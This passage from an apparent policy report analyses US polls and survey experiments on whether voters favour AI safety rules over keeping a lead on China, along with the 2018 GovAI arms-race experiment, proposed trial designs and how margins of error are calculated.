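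Three quarters of the respondents said it was important to them for the United States to have power and influence around the world, and 48% called it very important. Most (63%) also said China already had a technological advantage, and 47% thought it had overtaken the United States in power or would do so within five years.

This helps explain why so many people who worry about China still want oversight of AI. If they think a Chinese lead would be regrettable but unlikely to change their lives, they have less reason to accept a dangerous technology to prevent it. The same attitude could weaken the theft frame, though, because voters who don't expect Chinese power to hurt them may see little urgency in protecting American models from Chinese spies.

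As with AI, older people were more worried. Among those aged 65 and over, 52% expected their lives to get worse, compared with 27% of those under 30. A narrow majority of Republicans also expected to be worse off, while most Democrats didn't.

Chivvis and colleagues conclude that the public probably wouldn't accept major sacrifices to stay ahead of China. Their survey didn't ask about sacrifices, and people sometimes make them for their country without expecting any personal benefit. The question was also about power in general. Someone who thinks a larger Chinese economy or navy would make no difference to daily life might feel differently about a Chinese lead in a technology that could take their job or attack their bank.

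## What voters choose when safety is set against a lead over China

People who say AI oversight and American leadership are both important haven't said which they would give up. Politicians who oppose AI rules argue that the country has to choose, and several pollsters have asked voters versions of that question. Voters usually choose safety by a wide margin. The exception was a September 2026 Politico poll that asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, on which the public was split.

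### Majorities for caution

Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a March 2025 poll in which 62% of voters wanted strict government rules to make AI safe and fair, even if the rules slowed innovation. 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. In the same poll, 65% of voters, including 80% of Republicans, called preserving America's lead over China a worthwhile goal. Most Republicans also chose strict rules, so at least three in ten must have held both views.

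That question didn't mention China, but one from Change Research did a year later. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of registered voters still preferred stricter rules when told that America might lose its lead in AI as a result. A majority could be 51% or 70%, so the result doesn't show whether naming China reduced support.

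Support may have weakened among Republicans. In 2025 most of them chose strict rules, while for 2026 Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The mention of China could explain a drop, but so could a Republican president's arguments against state AI laws during that year. Swartz also describes the 2025 question as a choice between stricter rules and the global competitiveness of American companies, but the option Change Research quoted at the time mentions slower innovation. This difference could affect the answers, because a voter might accept slower innovation everywhere but not a rule that helps foreign rivals.

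Gallup found a larger majority for safety in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer such rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

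In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults must therefore have wanted American AI to be ahead and still put the rules before speed.

Gallup's other results suggest that the choice depends partly on how much people trust AI. Among those who preferred speed, 56% trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 30% of those who preferred rules. People may also have disagreed about how much America could slow down without losing ground. Twenty-two percent thought the country was falling behind in AI, 12% thought it was moving ahead, 34% thought it was keeping pace, and the rest weren't sure.

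Gallup conducted that survey in April and May 2025, according to *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025). Opinion could have changed since, but there is little sign that Americans have become more enthusiastic about developing AI quickly. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey, found that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy had declined.

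In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked registered voters what the top priority of American AI policy should be. They chose careful development to address risks within the United States over rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations, by 80% to 19%. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together and drew the sample at random from a national voter file, so the result doesn't depend on people who sign up for online panels.

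*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities in every group urged caution, though men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to favor rapid development. The age pattern is the reverse of that in McLaughlin's 2024 survey, in which the youngest voters were the keenest on speed until the pollster mentioned China. Fox mentioned China from the start, which may have drawn older voters to the rapid option. But worry about AI among voters under 30 had also risen by 13 points in about two years, so they may have become more cautious for reasons unrelated to China.

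Voters who choose careful development don't necessarily want government rules. When Fox News asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28% chose the tech industry and 11% said AI should not be regulated. At least 19% of all voters therefore chose careful development but either trusted the industry most to regulate AI or wanted no regulation. Women and younger voters leaned towards caution more than others did, but Balara reports that they thought the industry should monitor itself.

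### The Politico poll

The strongest evidence against the safety advocates comes from Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

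Opponents of regulation have good reason to cite this poll. The survival of humanity is about as strong a reason to slow down as any, and the only downside was a possible loss of the lead. If Americans simply cared more about safety than about the race, a clear majority should have accepted that risk.

People had also just heard unusually forceful warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned that month and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The heads of the largest AI companies had also endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Only 26% of Politico's respondents dismissed such warnings from AI leaders as a marketing stunt. Advocates therefore can't easily explain the split by saying that the public had never heard the case for slowing down.

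However, some people may have rejected a slowdown because they thought China wouldn't join it. Like the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups, they might still support a binding international agreement. A question about falling behind can't distinguish them from people who put national power above safety.

Responses to another Politico question suggest that Americans also disagree about slowing down AI when China isn't the issue. Landymore reports that 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development, when the alternative was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits.

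| Politico's respondents | At least a "moderate" chance that AI destroys humanity | Pause development | Continue for the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Trump voters | 60% | 44% | 40% |

Fear of China is too simple an explanation for the polarisation over AI rules, although the headline of Goddard's article gives it as the cause. Harris and Trump voters were already 14 points apart on a pause when the choice was about benefits, and they differed somewhat in how dangerous they thought AI was. These differences probably account for some of their disagreement about falling behind.

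The same figures also offer some support for Goddard's explanation. Trump voters leaned slightly towards a pause when the alternative was the benefits of AI. If most of them rejected a slowdown that could end America's lead, the lead must matter more to some of them than AI's other benefits.

### A poll that left China out

On 15 and 16 September, the same week that Politico published its results, another pollster asked 1,007 likely voters what they prioritised most on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% weren't sure. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation. The question didn't mention China or any drawback.

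Support for safety was three quarters in one poll and about half in the other, but this difference can't be attributed to the prospect of falling behind China, because the polls also differed in their samples and questions. Politico interviewed adults in general and asked whether a slowdown with a possible downside was acceptable. The other pollster interviewed likely voters and asked them only to name a priority. The slowdown, the downside, the mention of other countries and the choice of sample could each account for part of the difference, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

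*Trump and AI* also names neither a sponsor nor a polling firm for the likely-voter poll, so readers can't tell whether anyone with a stake in the result paid for it or wrote the questions. For that reason, the poll deserves less weight than the Fox or Gallup surveys.

In the poll, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% had no opinion. More of them thought Trump put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%), although most put safety first themselves. In the Politico poll, Trump voters' attachment to the American lead may therefore reflect more than loyalty to the president's position.

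### How the wording changes the answer

The results range from a split to four in five respondents choosing safety, and differences between the questions could explain much of that variation. In the table, text in quotation marks comes from the polls or their published write-ups, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Date | Sample | Option for safety | Option for speed or the lead | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
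| March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Strict government rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI risk increases | 62% to 20% | Change Research |
| April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep "rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure | Gallup and SCSP |
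| December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% to 19%, with 1% "don't know" | Fox News |
| April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead in AI to China | Protecting America's lead | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research |
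| September 2026 | More than 2,000 adults | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind is acceptable, to reduce the risk from AI | It is not acceptable | Split | Politico |
| September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Safety" | "Innovation" | 76% to 12%, with 11% "not sure" | Not named |

Safety did very well in questions without a stated trade-off. Fox's respondents could choose careful development and still expect America to stay ahead, because neither option mentioned a loss. The likely voters in *Trump and AI* didn't have to give anything up either. The Fox result therefore shows that few voters consider the lead the first aim of AI policy, but not that four in five would sacrifice it for safety.

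Gallup and Change Research's 2025 poll presented slower progress, rather than a Chinese lead, as the downside of choosing safety. Only Change Research's 2026 poll and Politico's raised the possibility of losing the lead, and respondents who thought that unlikely could choose safety without much worry about it. None of these pollsters asked people to suppose that China would certainly overtake the United States, and support for safety might be lower if they did.

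It also matters what respondents had to give up to choose speed or fewer rules. Gallup's respondents could choose speed only by reducing rules on safety and data security, and Change Research's could choose fewer rules only by accepting more risk. Anyone worried about hackers or privacy had a reason to choose Gallup's safety option, even without thinking about advanced AI. That option also had the advantage of keeping rules that respondents may have assumed already existed. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that Gallup didn't ask people which rules they wanted to keep.

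Support for the safety option was lower when it demanded more. About four in five chose "careful development" or keeping existing rules, and 62% chose "strict rules". Politico's respondents were divided over slowing down, and just under half wanted a pause. This pattern would make sense even if voters cared nothing about China, because many people who like the idea of safety are wary of strict regulation and even warier of stopping. The difference in what the options demanded probably explains much of the gap between Politico's result and the others.

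Support for a policy can depend on the alternatives a survey offers. In a single survey, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 57% supported banning local data centres, but support fell to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead. Only 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules. If a poll like Politico's offered safety tests as an option, some respondents who accept a slowdown might likewise prefer the tests, and some who reject a slowdown might accept them too.

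Fox's poll and Change Research's second poll show that mentioning China isn't enough to split voters. Voters also preferred caution to speed in AIPI's 2024 question about outpacing China. How a question uses China seems to matter more than whether it mentions China. Both options in AIPI (2025) promised to keep the lead over China, so the result can't be compared with one from a question in which choosing safety might mean losing the lead.

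The Fox and Gallup polls both found 80% for safety, but 19% chose speed in the Fox poll, compared with 9% in Gallup's. This gap may reflect how the polls handled unsure respondents rather than the mention of China. In Gallup's poll, 11% said they were unsure, compared with 1% in Fox's. Fox's published results put "don't know" in brackets, which pollsters usually do when interviewers accept an answer but don't offer it. If Gallup had pressed its unsure respondents to choose, and nearly all of them had chosen speed, the two results would have been almost identical.

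The polls are a little easier to compare if we leave out people who didn't take a side. Safety then gets 90% in the Gallup poll, 86% among the likely voters, 81% in the Fox poll and 76% in Change Research's 2025 poll. By the same measure, 60% supported limits on AI in the before-and-after test for America's New Majority Project, after hearing the case about China. Pollsters have found majorities for caution under many wordings, but those majorities are smaller when respondents must think about what caution would require and who might gain from it.

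Safety advocates can fairly say that voters reject the slogan that speed matters most, but not that voters would knowingly let China win. Opponents also go too far when they treat the split over a slowdown in Politico's poll as opposition to safety rules, since a company can test a model or guard its weights without a national slowdown.

### A survey with arguments on both sides

Voters in a real campaign hear reasons as well as options, and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to reproduce this in a survey of 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on AI, considered arguments for and against several proposals, and then judged each one. Under the main proposal, the government, or an independent body it had approved, would test AI programs before companies could use them for important decisions about people, such as who gets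 a loan, a job or medical cover. A program that failed could not go into general use.

Respondents judged ten arguments about this proposal. The figures come from the questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument about tests before use | Convincing | Very convincing | Convincing to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: AI errors have already harmed people, such as thousands wrongly accused of benefit fraud | 84% | 47% | 86% |
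| For: companies cut corners on safety to reach the market first | 84% | 40% | 86% |
| For: the government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | 39% | 83% |
| For: companies use AI to exploit their customers | 82% | 45% | 85% |
| For: many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | 33% | 77% |
| Against: federal officials could impose their own bias on AI | 69% | 25% | 73% |
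| Against: the private sector can deal with risks faster | 64% | 22% | 69% |
| Against: existing laws already make companies liable | 62% | 20% | 66% |
| Against: too much caution will hurt innovation | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Against: the market will solve the problem | 59% | 19% | 66% |

Most people found both sides convincing. At least 43% must have accepted both the comparison with new drugs and the warning about innovation, which came one after the other. So a poll showing that a majority finds an argument against regulation convincing doesn't show that a majority opposes regulation. The "very convincing" ratings separate the two sides more clearly, since more people gave that rating to every argument for tests than to any argument against them.

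In the end, 79% favoured the tests, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. The programme had found 81% support overall in March 2024.

The final question allowed respondents only to favour or oppose the tests, but some of the support was lukewarm. Just before it, they had rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70% gave it 6 or more. So at least 9% of the sample favoured the tests despite rating them 5 or lower. The survey didn't measure support before presenting the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

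No argument in the questionnaire mentions China. The closest one in the debate over tests is the warning about innovation, that America could "lose out on many possible benefits", which was among the weakest of the ten. One argument in favour, that caution would strengthen confidence in American-made AI, did touch on international competition.

Opponents of regulation could reasonably object that the survey left out the argument about China. The programme says that experts from each side reviewed the arguments to ensure they were the strongest available. Yet it noted in its own press release that the White House had just opposed regulation on the ground that it would stop America from dominating AI. But few people would expect rules on how a bank's software approves loans to affect the race with China, and the survey didn't ask about tests for the most advanced models. The survey's 79% result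 is good evidence that support for AI rules can survive other counterarguments, but not that it can survive the one about China.

Respondents did hear about foreign rivals when they considered a treaty to ban weapons that fire without a human decision. One argument against it was that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or that cheated, would gain an advantage. Sixty percent found this convincing, including 65% of Republicans, but 74% of all respondents and 75% of Republicans still wanted the United States to work towards the treaty. The same argument included the claim that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so fear of rivals may explain only part of its appeal. Support for the treaty was down from 81% in 2024.

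The questionnaire also included an argument against regulation based on the fear of theft. One proposal would make companies tell the government how they had trained their AI, and the argument against it was that government data breaches could expose intellectual property. This convinced 59%, though 74% still favoured disclosure. Opponents of letting government inspectors examine advanced models could similarly warn that Chinese hackers would find the secrets easier to steal once Washington had them too.

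## What randomised experiments show about cause

Talk of China may not change what voters think of AI rules, though advocates and opponents of the rules both assume that it does and disagree about the direction. Many people had firm views on China long before anyone asked them about AI, so reading one more paragraph about China might not change their view of AI rules. Polls that make voters choose between safety and a lead over China can't show whether such talk has an effect, because pollsters ask everyone the same question.

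### Why chance has to decide who reads what

The effect of a message is the difference between what people say after reading it and what the same people would have said without it. Nobody can observe both. Comparing people who have heard a lot about Chinese AI with people who haven't is a poor substitute, because keen followers of political news probably differ from everyone else in many other ways. Statistical adjustment, as in RAND's regression, helps only with traits the researchers measured. The before-and-after test for America's New Majority Project had no control group, so it can't show what people would have said without the message either.

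Random assignment avoids this problem because it balances the groups even on traits that researchers didn't measure. To learn whether China messages change opinion on AI rules, researchers also need to include a group that reads nothing about China and ask participants about policy afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues randomised their messages but didn't measure support for any rule.

### The 2018 experiment on an AI arms race

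Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closest in 2018, in a study for GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and kept a sample of 2,000 that matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the researchers publicly registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

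All participants first read the same short news item. It said that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The control group, about a quarter of the sample, read nothing more. The others read one of three continuations, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full.

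The "stay ahead" text said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI research to keep America ahead of China, and to work with American companies to develop AI, particularly for military use. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

The war-risk text said that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

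The common-humanity text repeated the warning about accidents word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking's views. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also said that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then judged two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation included common safety standards, the closest the experiment came to asking about AI rules.

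The shares in the table come from GovAI's published answers. The average scores are calculated from the same answers, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Text after the shared news item | People | More military AI: agree / disagree | Average score | Cooperation: agree / disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% / 14% | 0.61 | 49% / 16% | 0.55 |
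| Stay ahead | 505 | 48% / 17% | 0.54 | 46% / 19% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 493 | 46% / 20% | 0.45 | 50% / 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 0.60 | 51% / 15% | 0.60 |

The "stay ahead" text had no clear effect on support for either statement. Its readers supported military investment slightly less than the control group did, though its supporters would hope for an increase. Support for cooperation was about three points lower, as safety advocates fear, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

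With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in agreement is around six points, so the true effect of the "stay ahead" text on support for military investment could be between a fall of about eight points and a rise of about five. An effect in that range could matter in a close vote, but the experiment would very likely have detected a rise of 14 points, like the one in the before-and-after test.

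### What the "27%" measures

Only the war-risk text made a clear difference. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it decreased agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, so the 27% does not mean that support fell by 27 points or that a quarter of supporters changed sides.

The 27% figure is the relative fall in the average score, from 0.613 in the control group to 0.446 among readers of the war-risk text. To calculate these averages, GovAI gave people who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample. The scale is four points long, so the shift was about 4% of its length. Relative changes look larger when the starting score is near zero. If the control group had averaged 0.2, the same shift would have been a fall of more than 80%.

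Most of the change was in how strongly people felt. Strong agreement with military investment was five points lower than in the control group, and total disagreement was six points higher. The text seems to have made some people less enthusiastic or more opposed, but the effect was modest.

The gap could also be partly luck. A rough calculation from the published answers, ignoring the survey weights, suggests a 1–2% probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large in the average score. That would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had made only one comparison, but they compared three texts with the control group on two statements. The probability of at least one such gap among six comparisons could be as high as 9%.

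The common-humanity text contained the same warning about accidents, yet its readers supported military investment as much as the control group did, so the warning can't explain the result by itself. Musk's mention of a world war may have frightened people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them.

### Support for military AI and for cooperation

Across the whole sample, answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation was slightly stronger among readers of the war-risk text, at −0.12 (GovAI, *Appendix C*). GovAI concludes that anyone warning the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the two policies, because many people don't see one.

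The low correlation fits what RAND found seven years later, when most people rated both American leadership and the monitoring of AI as important. But it may understate how far people see the policies as opposed. Some respondents tend to agree with any survey statement, which makes any two statements look more compatible than they are.

### Why it says little about AI rules today

The most serious limitation is that all four groups, including the control group, first read a news item saying that China and America were in an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured only what an extra argument adds once people have heard the race frame. If the news item itself had raised support for military investment by ten points, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the increase.

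Both statements were also about relations between states, and someone who wants the Pentagon to spend more on AI may still want strict tests for chatbots. The "stay ahead" text did not include the central claim of today's opponents of regulation, that rules are slowing America down, and neither statement mentioned theft.

Opinion may have changed since 2018, when few people had used a chatbot and the US government had not yet restricted China's access to advanced chips. Americans at the time did not clearly think their country was ahead. In a separate part of the survey, GovAI randomly assigned people to rate either American or Chinese AI research. Of those asked about the United States, 46% called its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 53% of those asked about China. An appeal to stay ahead may have made little sense to people who thought their country was level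 or behind. The appeal might work better now, or it might work worse because people have heard it so often.

### Emails to state legislators

Lobbyists and their critics both say that mentioning China works on politicians. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a relevant experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails about AI, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China, or one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and the control email only described the think tank.

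Emails that told stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and emails with expert information did just as well. Emails about economic and geopolitical issues attracted no more interest than emails about social and ethical ones, regardless of the legislator's party. If the China argument were especially persuasive to politicians, the geopolitical emails should have attracted more interest.

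But engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar, which doesn't show how a legislator would later vote. The emails went to legislative offices, according to the full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, so a member of staff may have done the clicking. State legislators also hear less from defence officials than members of Congress do. The experiment still casts some doubt on the idea that China is the best way to get a politician's attention.

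### Three very small experiments

Researchers have also posted three small experiments on online forums about AI. In one, 42 people from a forum's chat channel estimated how likely four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were over the next hundred years. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommended a military strike because a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. This group gave higher estimates for all four kinds. Their average estimate for mutual inspections of laboratories was 28%, compared with 23% in the other group.

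In a combined test, the probability of such a result arising by chance was 4%. Even if the effect was real, it was on people's forecasts, and someone can think inspections have become more likely without wanting them.

The other two experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured attitudes and found no significant effect. One led people through questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. The other used a similar scenario about a strike on China. Ninety percent of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, yet the two groups hardly differed in their attitudes to cooperation.

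We can learn very little from these null results because each group had only twenty people. With groups that small, a message would have to change support by about 44 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and hardly any political message has that large an effect. Support also had little room to rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6.

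### Indirect evidence from experiments on AI rules

Larger experiments have randomised other things, such as the content of the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports an experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of imaginary packages of AI rules. A computer randomly varied three features of each package: whether it aimed at innovation or safety, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the features were set at random, differences in how often people chose a package show the effect of each feature.

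People chose packages aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than packages aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

The American result is weak evidence against the claim that voters reject any rule that binds their country together with others, because an international label made Americans neither more nor less likely to choose a package. But no package mentioned a rival or the possibility of losing a lead. Respondents also read a balanced account of benefits and risks before they chose, which voters are unlikely to get from an election campaign.

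Across the seven countries, people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. The study didn't survey policymakers, but most of them belong to this group, which may help explain why the race frame seems more powerful in Washington than in polls.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an American experiment that measured the effect of short texts. The researchers assigned 2,142 people to a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one, or none. Half of the texts were attributed to a scientist and half to a journalist. Respondents gave most of their answers on scales from −100 to 100.

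| What people rated | Change after positive texts | Change after negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. The combined effect of the positive texts missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a lenient test that looked only for change in the predicted direction. The journalist's version did meet the threshold, with a fall of six points. Negative texts raised support for regulation by a slightly larger amount, and the evidence for that effect is somewhat stronger.

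The texts changed beliefs far more than they changed support for rules. If messages about China work the same way, a campaign could convince many people that China is stealing American AI and still gain little support for a law against it. The same positive text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies than on support for regulation, probably because both the text and the subsidy were about energy use in buildings. A poll with questions only about "AI policy" would not have shown this difference. The messenger made little difference, although scientists and journalists are less divisive messengers than Donald Trump or Elon Musk.

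### The missing test of the theft frame

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about Chinese theft of AI and then measured their support for security rules. Diffusion came close in Britain by asking about regulation with and without a mention of China, but its report doesn't discuss the answers, and the question wasn't about theft.

Several other experiments have randomised messages about China or foreign rivals but measured outcomes other than support for AI safety measures. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) gave 3,281 Americans accounts of a potential conflict with China and measured their support for civil liberties. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded Chinese internet users of the rivalry over AI, or of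 American sanctions, and found that they became more willing to share their data. Rivalry can apparently make people less protective of something they would otherwise guard. This result doesn't show whether it would make Americans less protective of AI safety, and the political setting in China is very different.

The most useful parallel comes from competition law. *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, a survey experiment, found that Americans were especially worried about rules that would put American firms at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The race frame appeals to the same fear. Telling people that the government uses antitrust law against foreign firms raised support for strong laws among highly nationalistic Americans and lowered it among the least nationalistic.

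A message about Chinese theft could divide people in the same way. If it raised support by five points among nationalistic voters and lowered it by five among an equal number of others, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the message did nothing.

### What a useful trial would need

Researchers can work out in advance how many people such a trial requires. Suppose that half of the public supports a security rule and that a message changes this by five points. The number of people needed to read each message is

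2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,568, or about 1,570.

The 2 accounts for the two groups being compared, each with its own sampling error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the people say yes, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. Because that difference is squared, halving it makes the required sample four times as large.

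| People per message | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points | Forum experiments |
| 500 | 9 points | The 2018 experiment |
| 1,570 | 5 points | None yet on the theft frame |
| 4,360 | 3 points | None yet on the theft frame |

Four texts would cover the main dispute. The first would be about something unrelated, so the control group reads nothing about China or AI. The second would say that Chinese hackers may copy the weights of American models. The third would be identical except that the hackers work for a criminal gang, which would separate the effect of naming China from that of mentioning theft. The fourth would say that America must stay ahead of China in AI, without mentioning theft or rules. The experiment would need about 6,280 people, slightly fewer than Blue Rose Research questioned in March 2026.

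With about 3,140 more people, researchers could add two texts. One would argue for corporate accountability, to test whether advocates would do better to leave China out. The other would combine the warning about Chinese theft with an opponent's reply that security rules would slow America down, because voters in a real campaign would probably hear both.

Everyone would then answer the same questions. One would ask whether the law should require AI developers to protect their models against unauthorised copying, and another would ask whether the government should remove existing rules on AI companies. The first should give no reason for the requirement, because mentioning foreign governments, as AIPI's question did, would expose the control group to the theft frame too. Tests before release and the speed of development also need separate questions. A single scale from "more rules" to "fewer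 rules" would fail to identify people who, after reading about Chinese hackers, want models protected from theft and everything else deregulated.

If the warning about Chinese hackers raised support for security rules and left the other answers unchanged, advocates could use it with some confidence. If it also raised support for deregulation, that would be the first direct evidence for the fear that any talk of China helps the other side. And if the warning about a criminal gang worked as well as the one about Chinese hackers, advocates could make the theft argument without mentioning China.

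Researchers should measure party and nationalism before anyone reads a message, because the message might change how people describe themselves. Testing whether an effect differs by five points between two groups of equal size, such as Republicans and Democrats, takes about four times as many people, or 6,270 per message. A second interview two weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. If 70% of people came back, the four-text version would have to start with almost 9,000.

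## How far these polls can be trusted

Even a better experiment on Chinese theft would depend on who answered the questions and how carefully. Many surveys about AI and China rely on people who sign up to fill in online questionnaires for small rewards, some of whom click through without reading. Advocacy groups pay for many of the polls and write the questions. Some of the resulting errors make measured support for AI rules too high, and others make it too low.

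### What a margin of error covers

The AI Policy Institute reported a margin of error of 4.2 points for its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In a simple random sample of that size, in which every voter has the same chance of selection, the margin for a result near 50% would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure.

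AIPI's margin is larger because of weighting. If a poll reaches only half as many young men as it should, the pollster counts each young man's answer twice, so the result depends more heavily on a few people. The design effect is the factor by which weighting raises the variance. A margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so AIPI's design effect is (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing the sample of 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 540, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people.

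The same calculation works for other polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports a second AIPI survey, and Napolitan News Service (2026) published a poll by RMG Research. AP-NORC (2026) recruits its panel at random. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026), for a survey of New York voters, is unusual in stating the design effect.

| Poll | People | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
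|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.85 | 540 |
| AIPI, January 2026 | 2,830 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1,670 |
| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 670 |
| Marist Poll, October 2026 | 1,448 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 800 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

AIPI's design effect is ordinary. The Napolitan poll is unusual because its reported margin of error is the one for a simple random sample. Unless RMG did no weighting, the real margin must be larger, and with AIPI's design effect it would be 4.2 points. A poll with a smaller reported margin is therefore not always more precise.

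Margins of error are much wider for each party. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats in the June sample. With the same design effect, the margin for Republicans is about seven points, and a gap between the parties has to reach nine or ten points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

None of these margins covers errors that a larger sample would repeat. If people who join survey panels differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct, interviewing ten times as many of them shrinks the margin but not the error. A larger sample also doesn't correct for a question whose wording makes one answer sound more sensible than the other. Marist warns that there "may be unmeasured factors" in any poll.

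### Who answers online surveys

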